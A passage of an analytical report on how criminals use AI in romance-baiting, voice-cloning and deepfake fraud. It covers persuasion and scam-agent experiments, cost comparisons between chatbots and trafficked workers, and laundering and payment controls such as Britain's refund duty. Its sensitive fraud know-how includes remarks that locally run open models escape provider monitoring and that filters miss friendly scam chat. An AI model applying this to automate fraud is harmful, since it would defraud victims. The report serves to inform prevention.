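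Only one participant worked out during the week that a partner was an AI. Once the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was a program, 20 of the 22 participants identified it, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Having a human partner for comparison must also have helped, and a victim of romance-baiting has no such comparison. Recognising a chatbot would protect only some victims, because a human operator with the same script would be just as dangerous.

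A week is also short compared with the months or years that Whitty's interviewees spent in false relationships. The chatbot sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, and people accepted its excuses, but they might have been less forgiving after three months. Newer models can process much more of a conversation at once than the one in this experiment, so they probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the researchers have not run a longer trial.

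### Persuading people to give money

Larger experiments have tested persuasion with small sums of real money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people chatted by text with either a language model or one of 18 professional fundraisers. The fundraisers were paid £140 an hour and came from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After about ten minutes, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

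The same team ran three experiments on political opinions, in which the AI was also more persuasive than canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. None of the human persuaders did better than the AI's average. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The AI's lead came from the speed and length of its replies. It wrote about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did as well as the coached debaters. A fraudster's chatbot has to work under the same limits, since 300 words arriving in a second would reveal that it is a machine. Gressel and colleagues limited their chatbot to 10 to 30 words a message. The donation result, where the AI wrote freely, probably overstates what software would add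 to a courtship.

A chatbot that matched a coached debater would still be much more persuasive than the average compound worker. The coached debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people recruited online. Unlike compound workers, however, the online recruits had no scripts and could not paste in prepared text.

Much of the AI's success came from making many factual claims. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. This tactic would matter most when an operator starts posing as an investment mentor and explaining returns, because a long message full of figures looks natural there but would look odd in the earlier weeks of a romance.

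The effects also fade. The AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after the conversations, and its effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Fraudsters avoid much of this fading by writing every day. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and what people do with a £1 bonus they received minutes earlier is a poor guide to what they would do with their savings. Still, the experiments make it hard to argue that a chatbot must be worse than a person at asking strangers for money.

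### What a week of conversation costs

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a unit of roughly three-quarters of a word. The website Live in the Future reports that in early 2026 a million tokens of output cost $0.40 from GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, and $14 from GPT-5.2, then one of the best models available.

A chatbot that sends a target 50 messages a day, each of up to 30 words, writes about 14,000 tokens a week that the target sees. Models also produce working notes, and the program needs summaries of earlier days, so a generous allowance for all writing is 250,000 tokens. Before each message the model has to read its persona, the summaries and the recent chat, perhaps 5,000 tokens, which comes to 1.75 million over the week. If reading costs a fifth as much as writing, the total is equivalent to 600,000 written tokens, which cost 24 cents with GPT-5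 nano and $8.40 with GPT-5.2.

Prices have fallen since. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of maths, science and games of skill falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $8.40 would fall nearly sevenfold in nine months, to about $1.20 by late 2026. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, and none of them measures friendly conversation.

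For human operators, Akshit's team paid $800 a month to a worker who brought in the $10,000 target, and the compound had bought him for $5,000. The table spreads that $5,000 over a year and assumes each worker keeps up 30 conversations.

| Who writes | 30 conversations for a week | One conversation for a week |
|---|---|---|
| Worker earning $800 a month | $281 | $9.40 |
| Worker earning $200 a month | $142 | $4.70 |
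| Unpaid worker | $96 | $3.20 |
| GPT-5.2, early 2026 | $252 | $8.40 |
| Model as good as GPT-5.2, late 2026 (estimate) | $37 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5 nano, early 2026 | $7 | $0.24 |

The table leaves out the workers' food, housing, guards and supervisors, and the chatbots' programmers and supervision. None of these experiments tested whether a model as small as GPT-5 nano could keep someone's affection for weeks.

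The table is consistent with the insiders' view that trafficked workers cost less than a model, if the workers are unpaid and the compound wants one of the best models at early-2026 prices. That advantage would not have lasted long, because at Epoch's rate the model's cost falls from $8.40 to $3.20 in under five months. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year once a level of performance is two years old. Even at that rate, the same fall takes about seven and a half months. Either way, model prices have probably dropped below the cost of a bought worker.

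Compounds have other reasons to keep their captives. Once they have spent the $5,000 to buy someone, an unpaid worker costs them only food and guarding. Amerhauser and Thill (2025), in *The business of exploitation*, report that many workers receive little or no base pay, and that compounds withhold wages and overcharge for food and medicine until the workers are in debt. Families also pay ransoms. One of Gressel and colleagues' interviewees said relatives had paid $40,000, enough to keep 30 chatbot conversations going for about 20 years at the late-2026 estimate. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told Wired that syndicates may not yet feel forced to automate because they profit from the workers as well as from the fraud.

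Automation might therefore first reduce recruitment, while the people already inside keep working. A new group with no building, guards or captives has a stronger reason to start with software.

Labour also costs little compared with what it brings in. A worker who meets the $10,000 target costs about $1,200 a month, counting pay and a twelfth of the purchase price, while a chatbot handling the same number of conversations would cost about $160. Replacing the worker saves roughly $1,050, only a tenth of the takings, so the compound would be worse off if the chatbot lost more than one in ten of the victims the worker would have kept. Managers therefore have reason to care more about whether software keeps victims than about its price. Payroll sheets that Akshit showed to Hansen suggest that many workers brought in only a few thousand dollars a month, and managers would risk less by replacing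 those workers first.

A Yahoo Boy, who could earn little from lawful work, would gain from a chatbot mainly by holding more conversations. Fifty targets at 15 minutes each would take him twelve and a half hours a day, close to the most one person can do. The small model could talk to 500 for about $120 a week. That weekly cost is more than six months of the lawful wage in Barragan's Lagos suburb, so he would probably have to start with fewer targets and expand as victims paid.

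### Why people still ask for the money

The insiders told Gressel and colleagues that syndicates leave the demand for money to their most skilled operators because a mistake at that stage can waste weeks of work. The operator has to improvise if a victim hesitates, asks to withdraw everything or mentions a worried daughter. The same senior staff run the fake investment platform, invent its transactions and arrange the laundering.

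Managers also have a reason to keep low-level staff away from the money, since workers might seek help from victims or steal payments. Hansen describes a Pakistani captive in Akshit's compound who used his messages to beg his targets for help, until a team leader reported him and guards beat him with electric batons. Another worker told the researchers that he never learned how the victims lost their money, because he had to transfer the account once the relationship was stable. A chatbot would not plead with a victim or run off with a payment, so this concern would not stop a manager from giving software the last stage as well.

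The cost of mistakes is a more durable reason to keep human operators. Suppose a senior operator earns $5,000 a month and closes 20 victims who lose $3,000 each, so the operator's pay comes to $250 per victim. A program that cost nothing to run but failed to close one in ten of those victims would cost the syndicate an average of $300 per victim. If each victim lost $100,000, the same failure rate would cost $10,000 per victim. Syndicates therefore have little reason to automate large demands until they are confident that a program does at least as well as their best people, and they cannot get that confidence from the experiments with a £1 bonus and a free app.

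Gangs have more reason to use chatbots for small demands than for large ones. If chatbots bring several times as many people to the point of paying, the few senior operators in a division cannot talk to all of them. They would have to ignore the poorer victims or leave them to software. The first investment, usually $250 in Akshit's compound, is a natural place to try this, since a failed attempt loses little money and a person can still make the larger requests if the victim pays.

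Safeguards may stop chatbots from replacing human operators for a time. Friendly chat looks innocent, and the commercial filters that the researchers tested did not recognise it as fraud, but a request to move savings to an unknown investment site is easier to spot. If syndicates ran an openly available model on their own machines, no provider would be watching the conversation, and they would no longer have this reason to keep human operators.

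The fake platform is not much of an obstacle either. One trafficked worker had heard that a copy of such a website, with its source code, cost a little over $200. The victim's deposit still has to go to a real bank account or cryptocurrency wallet, and the senior staff who demand the deposit also have to make sure the account or wallet can receive it.

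## Cloned voices, swapped faces and automated calls

A scam can fail after weeks of careful messages if the victim asks for a phone or video call and the operator has the wrong voice, accent or face. Fraud networks have usually relied on real people to handle these requests. In the London lottery fraud, girlfriends provided female voices, and the lieutenants posed as one another's boss. Other networks hire stand-ins. *Beautiful Scammers For Hire. Will Travel Too*, a post on the fraud consultant's blog Frank on Fraud, describes an advertisement offering scammers "real-life models" for video calls, voice calls, identity checks and even meetings in person.

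### What the tools need and whom they replace

Voice-cloning software needs only a short recording of the person it imitates. *AI-powered scams*, an advice page from the City of Roseville, California, puts the requirement at a few seconds of audio from a social media post. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), a research survey, puts it at under 30 seconds. Related software changes an operator's own speech, including the accent.

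Live face swapping needs pictures of the face to be copied, a powerful graphics processor, and a person in front of a camera, whose movements the copied face follows. Fraudsters therefore still need someone to take the call, but they have a wider choice of who that can be. Making a short video from a still photograph is easier and takes only a phone, but the video cannot be used to answer questions live.

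These tools matter more when the victim already knows the person being impersonated. A network that invents "Jessica Morris" needs only a plausible female voice, which ordinary speech software can supply, because no victim has heard her speak. Cloning helps when a fraudster poses as a victim's daughter or an accountant's director, because the victim knows the real voice. Before cloning, a fraudster needed a gifted mimic for this or had to keep to email.

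The savings on invented characters are modest. The London lieutenants played the boss without being paid for it, and software could make the women's phone calls but not do the money-mule work that some of the women also did. A Yahoo Boy working alone gains more, because he may have no woman he can ask to make the calls and may lose the victim if he keeps refusing to call.

### Yahoo Boys with new faces

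Press interviews and fraudsters' own channels both show Yahoo Boys using these tools. Friday Digital's *Young men who set up international romance scams have evolved* (April 2026) describes how a 20-year-old in Lagos, whom the magazine calls Jason, turns a woman's photograph into a video of her smiling and greeting the victim. He had been sending such videos for about a year. According to the article, fraudsters used photographs they found online until two or three years earlier, and a request for a video or phone call sometimes exposed them.

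Others swap faces live. Frank on Fraud's *Yahoo Boy Reveals His Deepfake AI Scam Secrets* describes a YouTube channel that demonstrates face-swapped calls with elderly women and recorded messages that use a cloned face and voice. The channel also advises viewers on buying laptops powerful enough for the work. The cost of such a laptop is an obstacle for a fraudster who owns only a smartphone, so live swapping probably spreads first among those who already make money or share equipment.

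The most systematic evidence comes from *‘Yahoo Boys’ Telegram Channels Adopt AI Tools and New Tactics*, published in October 2026 by Open Measures, a company that monitors harmful online content. Its researcher searched Telegram for channels with "yahoo" in their names and found four, with a total of 6,629 posts in 2026. Some posts discussed face swapping and voice cloning, and some group leaders sold "VIP classes" and packages of AI tools.

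The 6,629 posts include everything the channels published, not just posts about AI, so their number does not measure interest in AI. Only the owners post in the four channels, and those who sell lessons have a reason to exaggerate how well the tools work. A seller of training could also stage the YouTube demonstrations. The market in lessons suggests that many fraudsters want these skills and cannot easily teach themselves, but it does not show how many have used them on a victim or earned more by doing so.

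### When the victim knows the voice

The best-known company cases all involve someone posing as a senior colleague or client. In 2019 a caller imitating the voice and German accent of a chief executive persuaded the head of a British energy subsidiary to send €220,000 to a supposed supplier, according to *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025). The money went through a Hungarian account to Mexico. In 2020 a bank manager who thought he was speaking to a company director authorised 17 transfers worth $35 million. Forged emails supported the caller's story.

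The largest well-documented video case is the 2024 loss at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong. AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, reports that a finance employee joined a video call with the chief financial officer and other colleagues, all of whom were fake. The employee then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25 million). The fake colleagues probably mattered as much as the fake chief financial officer, since an employee who doubts a superior would normally look to the others on the call.

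The Philadelphia Fed, part of the US central bank, reports that some callers who impersonated executives obtained a transfer within 10 to 30 minutes of first contact. They can work faster than romance fraudsters, who spend weeks building trust, because the victim already trusts the real executive.

Even with a perfect clone, the caller must know who can make payments, which supplier or deal to mention and when the real executive is out of reach. The London invoice fraudster got this kind of information from stolen mailboxes. The network also needs accounts that can receive a very large sum. The mules in the London case handled £1,000 at a time, far less than fifteen transfers of $1.7 million.

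### Counting the cases

*AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* (2026) is the widest academic collection of incidents, covering 167 documented cases of fraud with AI or deepfakes (faked audio, images or video of real people) worldwide between 2019 and 2025. It analyses them using a criminological theory in which crime depends on motivated offenders, suitable targets and the absence of anyone able to protect those targets. Cases rose sharply after 2022. Victims shifted from companies towards individuals, and losses, at first concentrated among companies, increasingly fell on individuals too.

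One would expect this shift if fakes became cheaper. When a convincing clone took skill and money, only a company payment could justify making one, but once it costs a few dollars, a pensioner's savings are enough. Changes in reporting could produce the same pattern. A fraud enters such a collection only if the victim notices it, suspects AI and tells someone who publishes the story, and all of these became more likely after ChatGPT made the subject familiar. Unless somebody recorded the call, the victim's memory is also the only evidence of whether the voice was a clone or a good human mimic.

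The collection's 167 cases average about 24 a year worldwide, while the FBI's 2025 report counted about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The cases are therefore a small and unrepresentative sample, useful for seeing how such frauds work but much weaker as a measure of growth. The finding that Chinese regulation reduced exposure to AI fraud has a similar problem, since a fall in published cases could also mean that the press reported fewer of them.

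Security companies, which usually sell protection against these attacks, publish much more dramatic figures. The same framework paper lists some of them: four times as many deepfakes detected in 2024 as in 2023, a 1,300 per cent rise in deepfake fraud attempts on call centres from 2024 to 2025, and a 300 per cent rise in face-swap attacks between 2023 and 2025. These figures count detections or attempts, so a company that gains customers or improves its software will find more of them even if criminals do nothing new. The percentages also leave out the starting number, so a 1,300 per cent rise could mean an increase from 10 attempts to 140 or from 10,000 to 140,000.

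Some forecasts look doubtful. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, repeats a prediction that AI-made documents, which made up 11.9 per cent of deepfake fraud in 2025, would grow by 3,892 per cent in 2026. Even if every other kind of deepfake fraud stayed level, the total would be more than five times as large in one year. The World Economic Forum (2025) reports that the identity-checking company Sumsub found identity fraud falling in volume worldwide while attacks became more complex. Sumsub has no commercial reason to announce a fall, so that finding deserves more weight than its claim about complexity.

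### Whether listeners can tell

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) report the largest recent test of cloned voices. They used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 Americans from only two short recordings of each person, and recruited 604 listeners in two groups.

One group heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other a clone of the same speaker, listeners said "same person" about 80 per cent of the time. When the clips came from two different people, whom the researchers had matched for similar voices, the typical listener said "same person" for 11 per cent of pairs.

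The other group heard single clips, half of them cloned, and judged whether each voice was real. They correctly identified 61 per cent of the clones and 67 per cent of the real voices, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They did better with longer clips and unscripted speech, which suggests that fraudsters benefit from keeping cloned calls short.

Better source recordings remove most of the remaining difference between cloned and real voices. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that clones made from about four minutes of speech per person could sound as real as human recordings. Listeners also rated the AI voices as more dominant, which would suit someone posing as a company director. However, the researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the clips, including the human ones, so listeners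 lacked some of the clues they would have in an ordinary call.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 listeners judged whether the voices in 16 clips were human or AI. The clips were openings of typical scam calls about banks, taxes and prizes, and the listeners were right 37.5 per cent of the time. The researchers describe this as worse than chance, but listeners could also answer "unsure", which counted as wrong, so 50 per cent is not a fair benchmark. Most listeners made errors in both directions. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones. Listeners treated "um" and short pauses as signs of a real person, although the researchers had written the same hesitations into both versions. The voices were generic, so the results apply to invented callers, not to clones of people the listener knows.

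Training has not helped much so far. The nine listeners in Bhatti and colleagues' study who had taken part in security awareness programmes got about 40 per cent right, hardly better than the whole group. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief practice changed listeners' brain responses to artificial voices without improving their answers. The researchers hope longer, specialised training would do better.

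None of these experiments tested the voice of a close relative. A mother may well notice something wrong in a clone of her son's voice that strangers would miss. But in a real scam she would hear it over a phone line, be told that her son had been arrested or hurt, and have no warning that the voice might be fake.

Even at the 61 per cent that Barrington and colleagues found, listening for fakes is an unreliable way to catch cloned calls. Suppose that one in every thousand calls a person receives from a relative is a clone. At the experiment's error rates, that person would wrongly suspect the real relative in about 326 of the thousand calls and would still miss the clone four times in ten. With so many false alarms, people in practice stop listening for fakes.

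### Phone calls without a caller

Someone must still decide what a cloned voice says, and in 2024 researchers began testing systems in which a language model does this. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) describes agents that talked to a victim while operating real websites, including a bank's. The agents attempted five kinds of fraud five times each, and nine of the 25 attempts (36 per cent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 20 per cent for a bank transfer to 60 per cent for stealing an email password. Many attempts failed because the agent misheard a password or username. A successful fraud cost less than 75 cents on average.

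That average leaves out the failures. The bank transfer cost $2.51 and worked once in five tries, so if the failed attempts cost as much, each success cost about $12.50, which is still far less than most bank accounts hold. More importantly, one of the researchers played a victim who believed everything, so they tested whether the software could carry out a theft, not whether it could deceive a real target.

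*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI callers could persuade people to reveal sensitive information by phone, a form of phishing known as "vishing". The researchers paid 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company and take three calls, one of which tried to obtain a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct phone number. Participants did not know that the callers were programs. They were split into four groups of 60, which received increasingly strong warnings.

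| What participants heard beforehand | Gave up the information | Cost per success, at 38.5 cents a call |
|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 (77 per cent) | $0.50 |
| Also: do not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58 per cent) | $0.66 |
| Also: examples of what counts as sensitive | 23 of 60 (38 per cent) | $1.00 |
| Also: criminals have already attacked the company by phone | 20 of 60 (33 per cent) | $1.16 |

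Examples of what to protect seem to have helped more than news of earlier attacks, although groups of 60 are too small to be sure of this difference. The warnings protected people who heard them by cutting successes by more than half, but they raised the fraudster's cost per success only from 50 cents to about a dollar, so the fraud would still be profitable.

The success rate was probably higher because the participants had nothing of their own to lose and were paid to play a role that included being helpful on the phone. They had also agreed to pick up, whereas many people ignore calls from unknown numbers. On the other hand, the system often paused for two seconds or more before replying and sometimes interrupted people, faults that newer voice systems have largely overcome.

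After learning that the callers were programs, 82 per cent of participants said they had realised it at once or after a few exchanges. Hindsight probably inflated that figure. But if it is roughly right, at least a third of all participants both recognised a machine and gave away the information, though some may have realised only on a later call. Legitimate companies also use automated callers, so an artificial voice alone is not a reason to refuse.

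At 2024 prices the program was not obviously cheaper than a person. The average scam call lasted 109 seconds. A compound worker who costs $281 a week, as in the earlier comparison, and works 15 hours every day costs about 8 cents for a call of that length, while the program's speech and language software cost 35 cents. The phone line would add about 3 cents to either. But a worker also spends hours waiting for someone to answer, and one who talked for less than a quarter of his shift would cost more per call than the program did. Speech synthesis, which made up 72 per cent of the program's cost, may also have become cheaper in the two years since.

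For a Yahoo Boy, the attraction is again the number of calls he can make. He can keep up fifty conversations by text but only one by phone, so automation removes a tighter limit on calls than on chat. An automated caller can also speak with a local accent in languages the scammer does not know. But speech takes time to hear, so the caller cannot deliver hundreds of words in an instant, an advantage that chatbots had in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

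### Checks that do not depend on the ear or eye

*The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) points out that a phone conversation often leaves no time to analyse a recording afterwards, so software that detects fakes has to work during the call. Simpler checks require the caller to provide something they cannot copy from a recording, so nobody has to judge whether the voice is real.

Calling back on a known number is the most useful of these. A fraudster can imitate a director's voice, but if the accountant hangs up and dials the number in the company directory, the real director answers. The experiment with the secretaries gives some support for this habit. Of the 116 people who did not give up the information, 48 never refused outright. They offered to pass the caller to a colleague or asked for the request by email, and the program then hung up. People who find it hard to refuse a superior can likewise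 say that they will ring back.

The number must come from somewhere the caller does not control. When one participant asked the program for its phone number, it invented one. An altered invoice may list the fraudster's phone number as well as his bank details, so an accountant should use the number on an older invoice or in the supplier's contract. Replying through the same account is no safer. Jason's associates buy hijacked Facebook and Instagram accounts and write to strangers as their owners, and a fraudster with such an account could also answer the owner's worried relatives.

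Families can agree on a code word that anyone claiming to be a relative in trouble must give. It costs nothing, and cloning software cannot extract it from public recordings. No experiment has tested how well it works under pressure. It can fail if people forget the word, or accept that a sobbing grandchild has forgotten it. It can also fail if the caller poses as a lawyer or police officer speaking for the grandchild, because nobody then expects the word. Calling the grandchild's own phone works in both situations, provided the grandchild picks up.

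Companies can require a second person to approve any large payment or change of bank details. How much this helps depends on how independently the two people judge the request. One in three secretaries in the most strongly warned group gave in. If two employees each had that chance of being deceived and decided independently, both would approve the payment one time in nine. If the second merely trusts the first, or sits in on the same video call, the chance stays close to one in three. The Hong Kong fraudsters filled a meeting with false colleagues, and a second approver who joined it would have seen the same faces. An approver who instead called the finance chief on a known number would have had a good chance of stopping the first of the 15 transfers.

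The rule works best against a single urgent request, because it removes the 10 to 30 minutes in which these frauds succeed. It also delays some honest payments, and a small firm may have only one person who handles money. Directors can undermine the rule too, because if the real chief executive regularly phones to demand an exception, staff have no reason to be suspicious when a fake one does.

All three checks assume that a real person exists somewhere else and can deny having made the request, so they do little for the victim of a romance fraud. The only number she has for her fiancé is the one the operator gave her, and the operator answers it. Video calls once exposed some impostors, but they no longer prove much, and a hired model can pass even a meeting in person. The closest thing she has to a second approver is a relative or a bank clerk who asks what the payment is for, and operators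 often coach victims to expect that question.

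## Moving the money, and the payment controls that stop it

A victim who has decided to pay still has to send the money to a bank account or a cryptocurrency address. Banks open accounts only in the name of a person or company, so a fraudster using a bank account has to borrow a name and move the money on before anyone objects.

### From the victim's bank to the fraudster

In the London invoice fraud that Lusthaus and colleagues describe, the launderer gave the fraudster a mule's account details to put on a genuine invoice. The launderer's team watched for the payment, then moved it into other accounts in Britain and abroad, £1,000 at a time. Mules withdrew the cash and gave it to a mule herder, who passed it to the launderer. The launderer paid the fraudster partly in cash and partly by transfer to a Nigerian bank account.

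The mule who receives the victim's payment is the easiest person to trace, because his name is on the account. Since 30 December 2025, people in Singapore who give away an account, a SIM card or a login for Singpass, the national digital identity, have faced up to 12 strokes of the cane (Singapore Police Force, *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*, 2026). They can also lose access to banking and mobile phone services. These restrictions can apply to people who are still under investigation (Singapore Police Force, earlier statement, 2026), so some innocent people may lose access too.

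Launderers usually move faster than investigators. In the first half of 2026, police in Singapore and nine other jurisdictions seized about S$207 million from more than 101,000 frozen accounts, or roughly S$2,000 an account. That average probably combines a few accounts that still held large sums with many that launderers had already emptied. In Britain, Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that victims' banks recovered only 16 per cent of the value of claims that qualified for a refund. APP stands for authorised push payment, a transfer that a fraudster tricks the victim into making.

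### Paying in cryptocurrency

A victim who pays in cryptocurrency often does the first part of the laundering. She opens an account in her own name at a lawful exchange, buys coins with a bank transfer and sends them to a wallet the operator specifies. A wallet is an address on a public ledger, and anyone can create one without giving a name. The fraud network can pass the coins through more wallets, but eventually somebody has to sell them for ordinary money, either through an exchange account opened with identity papers or to a trader who pays in cash or local currency.

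The fraudster therefore needs no mule in the victim's country, which removes one of the main limits on a West African network that targets Europeans or Americans. He still needs someone to sell the coins, but one trader can do this for many fraudsters.

Networks can also hire launderers. The best-known marketplace for this was Huione Guarantee, a Chinese-language market on Telegram with links to a Cambodian company. Merchants advertised laundering services there, and the market held customers' money in escrow until the job was finished. Escrow partly replaces the introductions and threats that West African fraudsters rely on when they deal with strangers. Telegram closed the market in May 2025, and many merchants moved to similar ones.

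| Step | Bank transfer | Cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|
| The victim pays | A mule receives the money and risks prosecution and the loss of his bank account | The victim sends coins from her own exchange account, so the network has exposed nobody yet |
| The network moves the money | More mules receive small sums, and any of them may steal or talk to the police | One person who controls the wallets can do it, but investigators can follow the coins on the public ledger |
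| Someone turns it into cash | Mules make withdrawals in front of cameras, and a herder carries the cash | A trader or exchange customer sells the coins and may have identity papers on file |
| The fraudster gets his share | The launderer may cheat him | The trader may cheat him, unless a marketplace holds the money |

### What AI changes in cash-out

Recruiting mules takes a lot of routine messaging. Button and colleagues report that Irish police found a standard form on seized phones, and that new mules return it as a screenshot, usually on Snapchat. A chatbot could handle these exchanges with thousands of people at once and answer their questions. It would find more people willing to lend an account, but also more who change their minds, inform the police or keep the money. A chatbot can't deter theft in the way that a herder who knows where a mule lives can.

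Forged identity documents and swapped faces could have a larger effect, because they might let a network open accounts without a mule. If a bank's online checks catch 19 out of 20 forgeries, a criminal who makes 20 attempts by hand gets about one account, while software that makes 1,000 attempts gets about 50. Banks can respond by looking for signs that many applications share a source, such as the same device or address. They can also limit how much a new account may receive, which makes it of little use for collecting a £30,000 invoice payment.

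Criminals can also get around these checks without forging documents. In the London invoice investigation, police found clear cases of banks opening accounts without adequate photo identification, years before today's image software. The investigator suspected that bank employees were helping, but could not prove it. In Singapore, police found a job-scam syndicate misusing Singpass logins, and an investigation into 20 users followed. If banks there rely more on the national identity system than on pictures of documents, criminals have more reason to obtain real people's logins than to forge documents.

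AI could also help with coaching, which means preparing victims for their bank's questions. An operator has to explain away each warning, sometimes while the victim is on the phone to the bank. A chatbot could do this at any hour. The experiments on chatbots and persuasion did not test whether people would follow a chatbot's coaching over their bank's advice.

### Checking the payee's name

When a British customer sets up a payment, her bank compares the name she typed with the name on the receiving account and warns her if they differ. The largest banking groups, which handle about 90 per cent of payments, began introducing this check, called Confirmation of Payee, in 2020. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which supervises British payment systems, later extended it to hundreds of smaller firms.

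The name check works best when the victim already knows whom she means to pay. An accountant who types a supplier's name and learns that the account belongs to a private individual has a good reason to stop, however convincing the email was. The check does much less against romance fraud, because the operator can give the mule's real name and say it is his lawyer's, and the name will match. A mule can also open an account for a company with a plausible name. Singapore had placed restrictions on 53 "corporate mules" by June 2026.

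Trustpair's *How Does Confirmation of Payee Help Protect People from App Scams* reports that the check cuts losses from some types of fraud by 20 to 40 per cent. Trustpair sells payment checks, so this is weak evidence. British consumers still lost £460 million to authorised fraud in 2023, three years after the largest banks began using the check, though they might have lost more without it. The check also causes honest customers a small but constant inconvenience, because people and businesses often use a different name from the one on their account, and each false warning makes customers more likely to ignore the next.

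Banks in Singapore discontinued nicknames on the payment service PayNow on 6 June 2026. Retail customers had been able to choose a nickname for payers to see, and scammers used this to pose as other people and organisations.

### Holding suspicious payments

In October 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore announced that banks would have to block suspicious transactions of more than S$25,000 or hold them for 24 hours, according to The Star's *Financial institutions, telcos in Singapore to be accountable to scam victims* (2024). The Singapore Police Force reports that stricter rules on payments that drain large sums from an account applied from October 2025. Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

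A payment delay helps more when the victim is likely to discover the deception during it. Callers who impersonate executives sometimes get a transfer within half an hour, and a day's wait gives the accountant time to reach the real executive. A woman who has believed in a fake fiancé for eight months will probably still believe in him a day later, so the bank needs to use the delay to talk to her. Singapore's police and banks do some of this by text message. In three operations in the first half of 2026, they sent more than 11,700 messages to over 9,180 victims and estimated that this averted S$99.5 million in losses. The estimate depends on how much more those victims would have sent without the messages, which nobody can observe.

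A fixed threshold may lead fraudsters to ask for smaller sums. Frontier found some evidence in Britain of more transactions per scam, for example where fraudsters encouraged several small payments instead of one large one. Romance frauds already work this way. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reports that victims make 9.7 payments on average before they realise what has happened. Holds also delay honest customers' payments, which matters most when they are buying something urgent or expensive.

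Some customers restrict their own accounts. By June 2026, about 589,000 people in Singapore had used the Money Lock service to put nearly S$49 billion of savings out of reach of online transfers, an average of about S$83,000 each. The lock protects them if a thief gets into the account, but a victim coached by a scammer can ask the bank to release the money.

### Britain's refund duty

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund most consumers who are tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The sending firm may deduct up to £100 and can refuse to refund customers who were grossly careless, unless they were vulnerable. Seers reported for Reuters in June 2026 that no other country required such refunds.

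Making the receiving bank pay half of each refund changed the incentives most. Under the earlier voluntary code, many banks already refunded their own customers, but a bank that held mule accounts had little financial reason to look for them. The PSR commissioned Frontier to compare losses before and after the change. Frontier grouped frauds by payment date and counted only those that victims reported within six months, so that the two periods were comparable. Allowing for the summer peak, monthly losses were about 21 per cent lower than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year.

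Frontier had no group of unaffected banks for comparison, so it relied on the pattern across firms to argue that the duty caused the fall. Fraud rates fell by 52 to 94 per cent at the five firms that had been receiving the most stolen money relative to their size, and by at most 23 per cent at the five that had been receiving the least. Firms with unusually bad figures often improve the next year anyway, which might explain part of this difference. Some managers also said that the duty had prompted their spending. One firm, whose chief executive led a review of its controls, added payment holds and closer monitoring of incoming money, and lost about half what it had forecast.

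The law on delaying payments took effect in the same month as the refund duty, and the PSR also extended the name check to more firms that month. So the 21 per cent is better read as the combined effect of several controls, with the refund duty probably the most important.

Banks object that the evaluation leaves out the frauds that take longest to discover. By UK Finance's count, authorised fraud losses rose 19 per cent in 2025 to £576.4 million. Much of the disagreement arises because UK Finance counts a fraud when the bank closes the claim, which may be long after the payment. Once Frontier left out investment fraud and used claim dates, the two sets of figures broadly agreed. But victims of investment fraud may take 18 months on average to report it, so nobody yet knows whether the duty has reduced romance-baiting. The PSR designed the policy and the banks pay for it, so both have an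 interest in the answer.

The duty costs firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year in prevention and administration. Their total spending on refunds has not changed, because they now refund a larger share of a smaller loss. Frontier subtracts the extra costs from the £73 million fall in fraud to get a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year.

Honest customers face more questions and delays, mainly on cryptocurrency and international payments, but use of the payment system has continued to grow. Only 24 per cent of consumers had heard of the refund policy in January 2025, which limits how far it could have made people careless, as some critics expected it would. Firms rejected just 3 per cent of claims for lack of care, although some firms told Frontier that the standard was hard to apply.

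### Where the fraud moved

The refund duty covers only payments between accounts at different British firms, so fraudsters have a reason to use other routes. After several stable years, consumers' losses on international transfers rose from an estimated £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The consumer organisation Which? also points to a sharp rise in transfers between accounts at the same bank, which the duty does not cover either. That route should be easier to police, because one bank can see both accounts.

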